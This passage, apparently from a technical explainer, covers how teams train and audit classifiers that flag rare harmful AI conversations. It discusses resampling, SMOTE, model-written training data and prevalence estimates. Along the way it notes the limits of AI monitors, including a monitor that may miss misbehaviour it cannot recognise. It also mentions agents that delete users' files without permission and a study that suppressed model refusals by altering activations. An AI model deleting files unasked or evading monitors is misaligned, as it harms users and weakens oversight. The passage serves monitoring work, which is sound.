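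Dal Pozzolo and colleagues work out when undersampling improves a ranking despite the lost data. Undersampling spreads out low probabilities and squeezes high ones together. It helps rank two cases with similar risks only if it widens the gap between their probabilities by a larger factor than it increases the typical error of the estimates. At the example's value of b, gaps widen only below a true risk of about 0.3%. The whole top and middle bands lie above that, so the theory predicts that undersampling makes the ranking worse there.

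Their condition is a rough guide because it assumes errors of equal size for both cases. In a simulation where 5% of cases were positive, full balancing raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75 among the 89% of cases that met the condition. The correlation also rose among the other cases, from 0.75 to 0.78, although the theory predicted a loss. Most of the gain was among low-risk cases, which a team with 500 reviews a day would never open.

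### When the assumptions fail

The odds formula assumes that the training cases are sampled at random within each class. It also assumes that the sampled cases in each class resemble the cases of that class that the classifier will later score.

King and Zeng illustrate a violation with a study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients also differ from the sample because they sought medical care, so the model mixes the effects of seeking care with those of cancer. A service makes a similar mistake if it takes its harmful examples from reviewed flags and its harmless ones from all traffic. The new classifier partly learns to predict what its predecessor flagged, and the 10 harmful conversations a day that the predecessor missed never enter the training data.

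Selecting harmless cases by score can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a team keeps every harmless conversation that scored above the old threshold and one in 1,000 of those below it. A conversation above the threshold with a true risk of 2% still scores 2%, while one below it with a true risk of 0.01% now scores 9%. No single value of b can correct this. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) derives a correction that uses each case's sampling probability, which works if the team recorded those probabilities. It can't be applied to types of case that had no chance of being reviewed, a problem known as selective labels.

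Many services will have no confirmed harmless conversations and will use unreviewed traffic instead, which King and Zeng call contaminated controls. At the example's prevalence, only one in 100,000 of these conversations is harmful, but the harmful ones are concentrated among the riskiest. The usual correction therefore estimates a true risk of 8% as 7.4%, which hardly matters, but a true risk of 50% as 33%.

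If harm also becomes more or less common after training, the team can adjust the odds again, but if the mix of harms changes, the ranking becomes wrong. Suppose 80 of the 100 daily harmful conversations were scams and 20 were cyberattacks, and a month later the numbers are reversed. If the two kinds are easy to tell apart, the odds of harm fall to a quarter for scam-like conversations and quadruple for attack-like ones. A possible scam with an 8% chance of being harmful falls to 2.1%, and a possible attack with a 2% chance rises to 7.5%, so the attack should now rank above the scam.

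The formula also assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities. A straight-line model of a curved relationship has to be wrong somewhere, and rebalancing changes where the errors fall. This can change the order of the cases, for better or worse.

### Why class weights fade in deep networks

Very flexible models have the opposite problem. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but after many passes through the data the effect had almost disappeared. The same happened when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Weights matter only when a model has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other,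 and a large network can avoid that trade by classifying every training example correctly.

Class weights regained some of their effect when Byrd and Lipton added a penalty on large network parameters, but how much depended on the size of the penalty. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment and also found that the influence of the weights faded.

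Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain why weights help at first. In their experiment on handwritten digits, two classes had 100 examples each and two had 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights also speed up learning at first but do not change the final state.

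Classifiers that train only a final layer, such as the probes some companies use for monitoring, fall between these extremes. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) derives the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates for a linear classifier with squared loss and normally distributed data. This weight exists only if the number of features is less than twice the number of rare examples, so a probe with 4,000 features would need more than 2,000 harmful examples. With 5,000 harmful examples, the weight is about 1.7 times the ratio of harmless to harmful cases. Equal error rates are a poor goal for a review team, since a 10% false positive rate would produce far more flags than it could review, but the result shows that a weight's effect depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the weight.

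A team therefore can't assume that a weight of 100,000 multiplied a network's odds by 100,000. If the effect of the weighting has faded completely and the network correctly puts a conversation's risk at 8%, the standard correction, which divides the odds by 100,000, lowers that to about one in a million. The team has to measure the shift on a natural sample, or use undersampling, where it at least knows which examples the network saw.

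### Good reasons to rebalance

The best reason to undersample is to reduce computation. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that the precision of a logistic regression's estimates depends on the number of rare cases, not the total. In the simplest version of Wang's formula, where the features carry almost no information, using h harmless examples for each harmful one multiplies the variance of the estimates by 1 + 1/h, compared with using all the data. Full balancing (h = 1) therefore doubles the variance. Keeping 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one adds only 1%, and cuts the example's training set from 10,000,000 conversations to 10,100. A strong classifier needs more harmless examples, because it depends on the few that resemble harm. King and Zeng advise two to five non-events per event, but their advice is for researchers who must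 pay to collect each one.

Wang shows that oversampling takes more computation than training on the original data and can make the estimates less precise.

Resampling also steadies the training of neural networks, which learn from small batches. With batches of 256 drawn from the example's traffic, about one batch in 390 contains a harmful conversation. Giving that conversation a weight of 99,999 produces hundreds of nearly uninformative updates and then one enormous one. Drawing harmful conversations more often spreads their influence evenly across updates, which matters most when training is short.

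Some weaker learning methods fail without rebalancing. Elkan notes that C4.5, a widely used program for building decision trees, often prunes its tree down to a single node when one class is rare, so the tree assigns every case to the common class. Rebalancing can prevent this, but so can leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing the probabilities in its final branches, which keeps the scores on their natural scale.

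## Synthetic minority examples and where they fail

A team can create new harmful cases instead of copying the ones it already has, either by interpolating between them with SMOTE or by having a language model write new ones from a description.

### The SMOTE rule

SMOTE needs each case as a list of numbers, called features. In the rule that Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) published in *SMOTE*, a program picks a harmful case xᵢ, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other harmful cases, and chooses one of them, xⱼ, at random. It then places a new example at a random position on the line between the two:

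new example = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

If one harmful conversation has features (2, 10), its partner has (6, 4), and λ is 0.25, the new example has features (3, 8.5). The program labels it harmful without human review.

Chawla and colleagues designed the rule because a decision tree trained on many copies of a rare case draws a tight box around that case. Placing synthetic points between rare cases makes the tree draw larger boxes. In mammography data with 260 abnormal examples among 11,183, trees trained with heavy copying were much larger than those trained with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the abnormal examples.

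The rule assumes that the space between two harmful cases is also harmful, that cases with similar numbers are harmful for similar reasons, and that the known cases cover the whole class. These assumptions may be roughly true of a few physical measurements, and much of the evidence for SMOTE comes from small tables. In the papers that Intharah and colleagues audited, half of the data sets whose size was reported had nine or fewer features.

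### What the theory predicts

*A theoretical distribution analysis of synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE)* (Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov, 2023) derives the exact distribution of SMOTE's synthetic points and shows that it need not match the distribution of the real class. The points lie between known cases, so they cluster towards the middle. *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance* (Elreedy and Atiya, 2019) measures this shrinkage by applying SMOTE to small samples from three large data sets. With three features, the synthetic points had about 11% less variance than the real class. With all 14 to 28 features, they had 23% to 28% less. The loss of variance grew when SMOTE used more neighbours and shrank when there were more real cases.

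*SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2013) shows that the loss of variance approaches a third when there are very many features. A case and its neighbour then behave almost like two independent draws from the class, each with variance σ². The new point is (1 − λ)xᵢ + λxⱼ, so its variance is [(1 − λ)² + λ²]σ², which averages two thirds of σ² over all values of λ.

The shrinkage also distorts distances. Under the same assumptions, the average squared distance from a new real case is 2σ² per feature to a known real case but 5/3 σ² to a synthetic point, which makes the synthetic point about 9% closer. Chance variation hides this difference when there are few features, but when Blagus and Lusa simulated two classes that did not differ, using 300 features, the nearest neighbour of any test case was a synthetic point. A service that flags conversations for resembling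 known harmful ones could therefore flag most of its harmless traffic after using SMOTE.

Synthetic points that share a parent case are strongly correlated. A thousand points made from 20 cases therefore provide far less evidence than a thousand independent cases, but most classifiers treat them as independent. If a team runs SMOTE before splitting its data, near-copies of the test cases leak into the training set.

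Some results look more favourable, but in the limit SMOTE offers little that copying real cases doesn't. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (Kamalov, Sulieman and Pedrycz, 2026) proves that the synthetic points converge to the underlying variable. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) proves that the distribution of the points approaches that of the real class as the number of real cases grows. It also shows that this happens because, with the default five neighbours, each point ends up almost on top of the case it started from. A plain copy of a randomly chosen case already follows the real distribution.

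A review team has far too few cases to be near that limit. Sakho and colleagues show that the typical distance between a synthetic point and its starting case shrinks like (K/n)^(1/d), for K neighbours, n cases and d features. Halving the distance takes four times as many cases with two features and about 1,000 times as many with ten. With 100 features, it takes more cases than any service will ever see. For a team with 20 cases and many features, synthetic points far from any real case are a bigger concern than near-copies. The problem is somewhat smaller if the features vary in only a few directions, as they may for text.

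Sakho and colleagues also prove that the density of synthetic points falls to zero near the edge of the class, so borderline cases, where a classifier most needs examples, get the fewest. Some SMOTE variants deliberately generate points near the border.

*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) compares SMOTE with random oversampling, which copies existing minority cases. Its upper bound on SMOTE's error is the bound for random oversampling plus a term that shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of harmful cases and d is the number of features. For 100 harmful cases, n^(−1/d) is 0.1 with two features, 0.63 with ten and 0.995 with 1,000, so in high dimensions extra cases barely reduce it. An upper bound can't prove that SMOTE does worse, but in simulations with logistic regression, SMOTE's excess error also rose relative to that of copying as features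 were added. Xia and Klusowski conclude that copying will often be better except in low dimensions. They measured error with the two classes equally common, so their result is weak evidence about the top 500 cases in a review queue.

### Twenty cases of three kinds

Suppose reviewers have confirmed 20 harmful cases: 12 phishing messages, 5 requests for malware, and 3 agent runs that deleted a user's files without permission. The three kinds are well separated, so each case is closer to all the others of its kind than to any case of another kind. A deletion run has only two others of its kind, so three of its five nearest neighbours must be phishing or malware cases. The table shows the result of generating 1,000 points, divided equally among the 20 cases.

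| Kind | Cases | Neighbours of another kind | Synthetic points | Points between kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 12 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 600 | 0 |
| Malware | 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 250 | 50 |
| File deletion | 3 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 150 | 90 |
| All | 20 | 14% on average | 1,000 | 140 |

Overall, 14% of the synthetic points combine unrelated harms, and the share is highest for the rarest kind. If a kind had only one known case, there would be no similar case to pair it with, so every point made from it would mix two kinds of harm. Elreedy and colleagues list this failure to account for small sub-groups among SMOTE's weaknesses, along with its tendency to place points in regions that belong to the common class.

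The space between phishing and file deletion is probably full of ordinary conversations, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Labelling synthetic points there as harmful raises the scores of the real conversations around them. If this pushed 0.01% of harmless traffic above the threshold, the example service would get 1,000 more false flags a day, twice its review budget.

Using two neighbours instead of five removes all 140 bad points here, but then the 150 points for file deletion lie on just three lines. A team can't tell how many neighbours it can use without creating bad points unless it knows the kinds of event. If it does know them, it can interpolate within each kind separately, but the file deletion points will still lie on the same three lines.

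Intharah and colleagues describe a simple proposed check that needs no classifier. It hides some of the harmless cases, runs SMOTE on the rest of the data, and counts the synthetic points whose nearest real example is one of the hidden cases. Of the 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues audited, only 6 examined the resampled data directly.

### Interpolating harmful behaviour

To use SMOTE on conversations, a team would first turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a language model computes from the text. SMOTE can average two embeddings, but the result may not be the embedding of any possible text. A reviewer can't read the result to check whether its label is right.

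SMOTE can produce misleading examples even with two features when harm depends on context. Suppose an agent at a clinic sends medical records to two patients, A and B. Sending either patient's records to the other is harmful. If the features are the owner of the records and the recipient, with 0 for A and 1 for B, the harmful runs are (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the harmless ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The point halfway between the harmful runs, (0.5, 0.5), is also halfway between the harmless ones, but SMOTE would label it harmful. An embedding that recorded "wrong recipient" as a feature would avoid the problem, but a classifier with that feature would hardly need synthetic examples.

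Long agent runs are even harder, because the harm can come from the order of the actions. Averaging the phishing run described earlier with one that deleted files doesn't produce a sequence of actions an agent could take.

Attackers also change their methods once a service starts blocking them. SMOTE places each synthetic point at random on the line between two known cases, so it covers a new tactic, or a kind of harm nobody has caught yet, only if that happens to fall between known cases. In the running example, the points would resemble the 90 harmful conversations a day that the classifier already flags and would do little to help find the 10 it misses.

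### Training examples written by language models

A language model can write a complete conversation that a reviewer can read and relabel. It has also learned from a huge amount of text about fraud, abuse and hacking, so it can draw on far more than the team's own cases. A team that has never caught anyone asking for help to poison a water supply can still describe the request and ask the model for 50 versions.

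The best evidence for this approach comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, then used them to train probes on another model's activations. They tested the probes on other data, mostly natural text such as medical notes and people's conversations with chatbots. The best probe had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 on the development data. The synthetic examples helped most when real ones were scarce, but they still improved the probes when there were 256 real examples to train on.

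Studies of offensive text also support using generated examples. In *GRAID*, Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) improved harmful-text classifiers on two benchmarks by adding such examples. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that synthetic toxic text can be as effective as real annotated data when labels are few.

These results don't show whether such a classifier would help a review team. At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. At the example service, a classifier that performed like the probe would find 43 of the 100 harmful conversations and raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although the researchers checked some labels by hand. Many high-stakes conversations, such as requests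 for medical advice, are also harmless.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compares generated and real examples more closely. Four language models wrote training conversations for probes that detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. When the training examples matched the kind of conversation in the test set, probes trained on real examples reached ROC areas between 0.99 and 1.00, while those trained on generated examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Generating more examples of the same kind did not close the gap. The comparison slightly favors real data because the real training examples came from the same sources as the test sets. In deployment, last month's harmful cases may not resemble next month's so closely. The test sets were half positive, so the ROC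 areas can't be used to tell how many false alarms would reach reviewers.

Results for harmful replies also varied widely between test sets. With up to 590 generated examples and a detailed prompt, the average area was 0.97 on everyday dilemmas but only 0.74 on a set whose harmful conversations came from people trying to provoke an AI system. The second set is probably more realistic for a review team.

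### How model-written examples go wrong

Generated examples are less varied than real ones. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others, first with generated conversations and then with real ones.

| What the probe detects | ROC area on other kinds, generated | ROC area on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
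| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The probes transferred better between generated kinds in every row, which suggests that the generators make different situations look too similar. A team that tested only on generated conversations would overestimate how well its classifier detects unfamiliar harm.

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, found a similar narrowness in vocabulary. They used language models to make neutral sentences toxic, then trained other models on the results to make toxic sentences neutral. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, compared with 293 in the least varied synthetic set. One generator used one swear word 15,413 times, more than twice as often as the most common swear word appeared in the human data. Every model trained on synthetic text scored worse on human-written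 test sentences, by 5% to 33%. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because one synthetic set had 386 different insults and still led to a 30% drop. Its source sentences were negative film reviews, and making them toxic often changed their meaning. The experiment tested rewriting, so the size of the drop may be different for classifiers.

The examples also reflect the generator's idea of harm, which may differ from the service's policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, reports that models tend to refuse to write some categories of abuse. Pletenev and colleagues stopped refusals by altering the models' internal activations. A team without a model altered this way might get hundreds of rude messages and hardly any usable examples of the most serious harms. Letting a model choose the labels too can make this worse. In *Feeding LLM Annotations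 to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did poorly on the rarer classes.

A third problem is that generated prompts tend to be grammatical, explicit and tidy, unlike most of what people type. If all the harmful training examples are generated and all the harmless ones are real, a classifier can separate them by style and learn nothing about harm. It would then miss a misspelled threat and flag a harmless letter that a user had polished with a chatbot. McKenzie and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when GPT-4o's first attempts relied on particular words to signal high stakes. They switched to generating situations first and conversations second, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

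Style may also explain some poor results on real posts. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that AI moderators did well on synthetic hate speech but poorly on real tweets, and suggests that they had overfitted to generated text. That explanation is a guess about how the moderators were built. Real tweets are also subtler and harder to label, which could account for some of the gap.

A team can look for such clues by training a second classifier to tell synthetic harmful examples from real ones. *SMOTE: Are We Learning to Classify or to Detect Synthetic Data?* (Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues, 2024) proposes this test. Higher accuracy means worse synthetic data. The test works for interpolated points as well as for text, but with only 20 real cases the results will be noisy.

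### Using generated examples with real ones

Real examples can make generated ones more realistic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for screening AI conversations and bases each synthetic prompt on a real or benchmark prompt, so that it inherits the length, tone and vocabulary. It does this for both harmful and harmless examples, so that style doesn't reveal the label. Checkervarty found that prompts written by a language model after seeing real samples raised the area under the ROC curve by up to 0.23.

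Generated examples are least useful for common harms, because reviewers soon collect real ones. In Checkervarty's experiments, 7 to 17 examples of one kind typically gave half the improvement available from adding examples of that kind. At the example service, reviewers recognise 32 harmful conversations a day in the top score band. A kind of harm that made up 1% of those would supply about 20 real examples in two months.

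Synthetic examples are better used for harms that the policy names but reviewers have rarely or never seen. Somebody still has to think of a harm before a model can write examples of it. For harms nobody has thought of, the classifier depends on what it learned from other kinds, and it can sometimes detect them. When Checkervarty left one kind of harmful reply out of the real training data, training on the remaining kinds typically still produced 76% of the improvement.

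Some real cases should stay out of both training and the prompts, because only held-out real cases can show whether the classifier finds real harm. A team with 20 cases might set aside 10. If the classifier catches 9 of them, its true recall on similar cases could be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

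## Estimating how often harm occurs

Testing on known harmful cases can't show how much harm nobody has found. To estimate prevalence, a team needs a random audit in which every case, whatever its score, has a known, nonzero chance of review. The chances don't have to be equal. If one conversation is ten times as likely as another to be sampled, the team gives it a tenth of the weight, and the estimate is still unbiased, meaning right on average. When harm is very rare, though, the estimate can still be far from the truth on any given day.

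### Simple random sampling and the rule of three

The simplest audit gives every conversation the same chance of being reviewed. The harmful share of the sample then estimates prevalence, and its precision depends mainly on the number of harmful cases found. With k harmful cases, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, so 100 cases give a 95% margin of error of about ±20% of the estimate. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) uses the same figure for YouTube, where random samples often contained no videos that violated the rarer policies. The example service would need to review about 10 million random conversations to find 100 harmful ones, which would take 55 years of its review budget.

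A sample with no harm in it still gives an upper bound. If the prevalence is π, the chance that n random reviews all turn out harmless is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest prevalence that would still produce an empty sample one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − π is about −π when π is small, so

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

If n random reviews find no harm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. At the example service, 500 random reviews with no harm give an upper bound of 0.6%, or 60,000 harmful conversations a day, while the true number is 100.

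A bound like this is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using cautious upper bounds in later decisions can backfire. If the example service treated 0.6% as the true rate, every conversation would pass the 0.37% threshold for review. The service would spend $20 million a day on reviews and catch 80 harmful conversations, which would be worth $80,000 to catch. The paper recommends starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything the analyst already knows about the rate, and carrying the full uncertainty into the decision.

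### Stratified sampling

A team can get a more precise estimate by sampling each score band separately. Let Nₕ be the number of cases in band h, and p̂ₕ the harmful share of the cases reviewed there. Then

estimated harmful cases = Σ Nₕ p̂ₕ

The estimate is unbiased however the team divides its reviews, as long as every band gets some and the draws within each band are random. The division with the smallest standard error, called Neyman allocation, gives each band reviews in proportion to Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the band's true harm rate and the square root is the standard deviation of a single label. This product is about 9,995 for the unflagged band and totals only 768 for the three flagged bands.

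| Band | Cases a day | Harmful | Reviews to find harm | Reviews to estimate prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 | 40 | 500 | 6 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| Low | 7,590 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Unflagged | 9,989,910 | 10 | 0 | 464 |

The allocation in the last column (rounded) is almost the reverse of the one before it. Reviewers following it would open fewer than one harmful conversation a day on average, instead of 40. The unflagged band gets so many reviews because it is so large that an error of one in 10,000 in its estimated harm rate would shift the estimated number of harmful conversations by 1,000, ten times the total in all the traffic.

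Neyman allocation cuts the standard error of the daily estimate from about 1,414 harmful conversations, under simple random sampling, to about 481. Simple random sampling would need more than eight times as many reviews to achieve the same reduction. The error is still almost five times the true total, however, and nearly all of it comes from the unflagged band. A team that used all its reviews on the three flagged bands for 30 days could estimate the average number of harmful conversations in those bands, 90 a day, with a standard error of about 6.

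The harm that the classifier misses is much harder to measure. The 464 daily reviews of unflagged conversations have about one chance in 2,150 of finding any, so a team would find a harmful conversation about once in six years. By the rule of three, a team that finds none in a day's reviews can conclude only that the classifier missed fewer than about 65,000 harmful conversations that day. Lowering that bound to 100 would take about 300,000 reviews with no harm in them, or the entire review budget for 600 days. Even then, if the classifier misses 10 harmful conversations a day, the sample has a 26% chance of containing at least one, which would raise the bound to 158 or more. The model and its users would also change during those 600 days.

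### Claims that a harm was "not observed"

A company's statement that it has not observed some harm means little unless the company also reports how many cases it examined, how it chose them, and how likely its check was to detect the harm. If a check detects a share r of harmful cases and finds none in a random sample of n cases, the 95% upper bound on prevalence is about 3/(rn).

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised no highest-level alerts in tens of millions of runs. If there were 30 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10 million on the rate of such alerts. The rate of serious misbehaviour could be ten times higher if the monitor catches only 10% of it, and the alert data can't bound the rate of any misbehaviour the monitor can't recognise.

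Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used generated conversations to study an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The system's automatic gate failed none of 100 conversations, while people reading the same 100 confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could not have found these defects because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also judged quality and wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the developers had not connected its judgements to the gate.

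How the team chooses cases matters just as much. If it reads only its 500 highest-scoring flags and finds no sign of a new kind of attack, it learns almost nothing about the other 9,999,500 conversations.

### Sampling in proportion to a score

Instead of dividing traffic into bands, a team can use the score to set each case's own chance of review. Let dⱼ be the probability that a single draw picks case j, and let yⱼ be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if not. After m draws with replacement, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator of the number of harmful cases is

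(1/m) Σ yᵢ/dᵢ

where the sum runs over the cases drawn. A draw picks a given harmful case with probability d, and the case then counts as 1/d, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. This holds even if the scores are wrong. A bad classifier makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

In the example, drawing cases in proportion to their probability of harm gives a standard error of 1,414, no better than simple random sampling. The calibrated probabilities add up to 100, so a conversation with a probability of 8% has a d of 0.0008. If it is harmful, it counts as 2.5 conversations in a sample of 500. A harmful conversation from the unflagged band, with a probability of 0.0001%, counts as 200,000. The team would draw one about once in 55 years, and on that day its estimate would jump from roughly 90 to more than 200,000.

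Liu shows that sampling works best in proportion to the square root of the probability. A top-band conversation is then 283 times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one, instead of 80,000 times. The result is close to Neyman allocation. One harmful unflagged conversation counts as about 21,500 instead of 200,000, but a single review can still raise the estimate to more than 200 times the true total.

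Overconfident scores make the weights more extreme. Suppose the classifier gives a harmful conversation a probability of one in a billion. If that conversation were drawn under sampling in proportion to probability, it would count as 200 million conversations, 20 times the day's traffic. Liu describes a safeguard called defensive importance sampling, which reserves a fraction λ of the draws, usually between 10% and 50%, for simple random sampling. No case can then count for more than 1/λ times what it would in a simple random sample. With λ at 20%, the limit in the example is 100,000 conversations.

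Without the safeguard, a team might also estimate a low-scoring band's harm rate as zero because past reviews found no harm there. If it then stopped reviewing that band, it would never discover that the estimate was wrong.

A common warning sign of extreme weights is a low effective sample size. The version that the statistician Leslie Kish proposed is

effective sample size = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

where aᵢ is the weight of the i-th reviewed case. One hundred equal weights give an effective sample size of 100, but 99 weights of 1 and a single weight of 100 give only about 4. In the example, 500 draws in proportion to probability have an effective sample size of about 50, compared with about 465 under Neyman allocation. Since even the Neyman sample usually contains no harmful conversations, a team should also keep track of how many it finds.

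Ordinary confidence intervals rely on the variation within the sample, so if the sample contains no low-scoring harm, they make the estimate look more certain than it is. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 reviews, samples with no positives in the low-risk group had standard errors 40% too small on average. In another simulation, intervals based on the normal distribution performed poorly until there were about 100,000 reviews. Liu recommends a stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each group. At YouTube, weighted sampling combined with estimates by score group more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the intervals by more than 30%.

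Unfinished reviews can bias the estimate as well. If staff review the highest-scoring cases first and the team calculates prevalence before they finish, the missing labels are mostly for low-scoring cases. Calculating the harm rate separately in each score group fixes this, unless harmful cases take longer to review than harmless ones with the same score.

### How Pinterest measures prevalence

The system that Dobi and colleagues built at Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year. It measures the share of views that go to content violating a policy, so a post with a million views matters more than one with ten. Each post's sampling weight is

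w = C^ν (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection. Both are 1 in production, so the weight is roughly views multiplied by risk. The small positive number ε is a floor that keeps every post eligible, even one with a score close to zero. Posts that have no score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median.

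The system then corrects for the unequal chances with a ratio version of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator:

estimated prevalence = Σ(Cᵢyᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/dᵢ)

The estimate divides the total weighted views of violating posts in the sample by the total weighted views of all posts in the sample, so it can't exceed 100%. The same sample also gives estimates by country, age of the post, or where on Pinterest people saw it.

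In three policy areas, using the risk score made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times higher than sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another. Pinterest keeps the prevalence levels confidential, so these figures don't show how well the method would work for harm as rare as one case in 100,000.

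Dobi and colleagues also tested the weighting on 300,000 simulated posts, about 0.5% of them violating, with 10,000 draws per sample. Raising the exponent γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violating posts made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few posts with very large weights dominated every estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of draws. The true risk in this simulation rises much faster than the score, so raising the score to a power of 1 or 2 has an effect similar to taking the square root of a calibrated probability, and a team with different scores would have to find its own exponent.

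Making the simulated risk scores less accurate left the estimates unbiased but widened their intervals by up to 63%. The intervals widened because fewer violating posts were found, while the effective sample size hardly changed.

Pinterest uses a language model that processes images and text to do most of the labelling, following a policy description that experts have checked. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's results with the majority votes of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people label a random part of the daily sample to check that the model is still accurate. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling is about 15 times faster than with human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. The system processes more than a million items a day, and Pinterest now measures prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

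On average, the models' labels were within about 3.2% of a human reviewer's accuracy, but models varied widely. In one policy area, one model's recall was 14 percentage points below a single reviewer's, while another's was 4 points above. A majority vote of three model labels had recall 5 points lower than a single reviewer's and a false positive rate 2.7 points lower, so the reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless posts in that test. The test set probably contained more borderline posts than ordinary traffic does, but even a tenth of that error rate would be a serious problem when measuring a rare harm.

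### Errors in the labels

If a reviewer or model recognises a share r of harmful cases and misjudges a share f of harmless ones, then

measured prevalence = rπ + f(1 − π)

When harm is rare, the second term can easily be larger than the first. At the 0.1% prevalence that Dobi and colleagues consider, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would nearly double the estimate. In the running example, the same labeller would measure a prevalence of about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate. The example's human reviewers misjudge 1% of harmless conversations, so they would overestimate prevalence a thousandfold. Missed harm has a much smaller effect. A labeller that missed half of all harmful cases and made no other mistakes would halve the estimate.

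These errors don't shrink as the sample grows. Checking the positives again helps more, and it takes little time because there are few of them. At the example service, 500 random reviews a day would produce about five positives, almost all false. If a second reviewer made mistakes independently of the first, the false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Even that rate is ten times the prevalence, and reviewers' mistakes usually aren't independent, because the same borderline conversations confuse many people. When Pinterest's measured prevalence jumps unexpectedly, the team labels the sample again and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to policy experts.

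A labeller that makes no false positives in a trial may still make them later. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) consider a test for a condition with a prevalence of one in 250,000. If the test never gave false positives, every positive result would be real, but with one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% would be. The rule of three also applies here, so 13,000 correct negative results are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3/13,000. At that rate, only 1.7% of positive results would be real.

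### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team that knows r and f can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

π = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had been positive for 208 of 221 infected women and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence could be close to zero or several times the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study.

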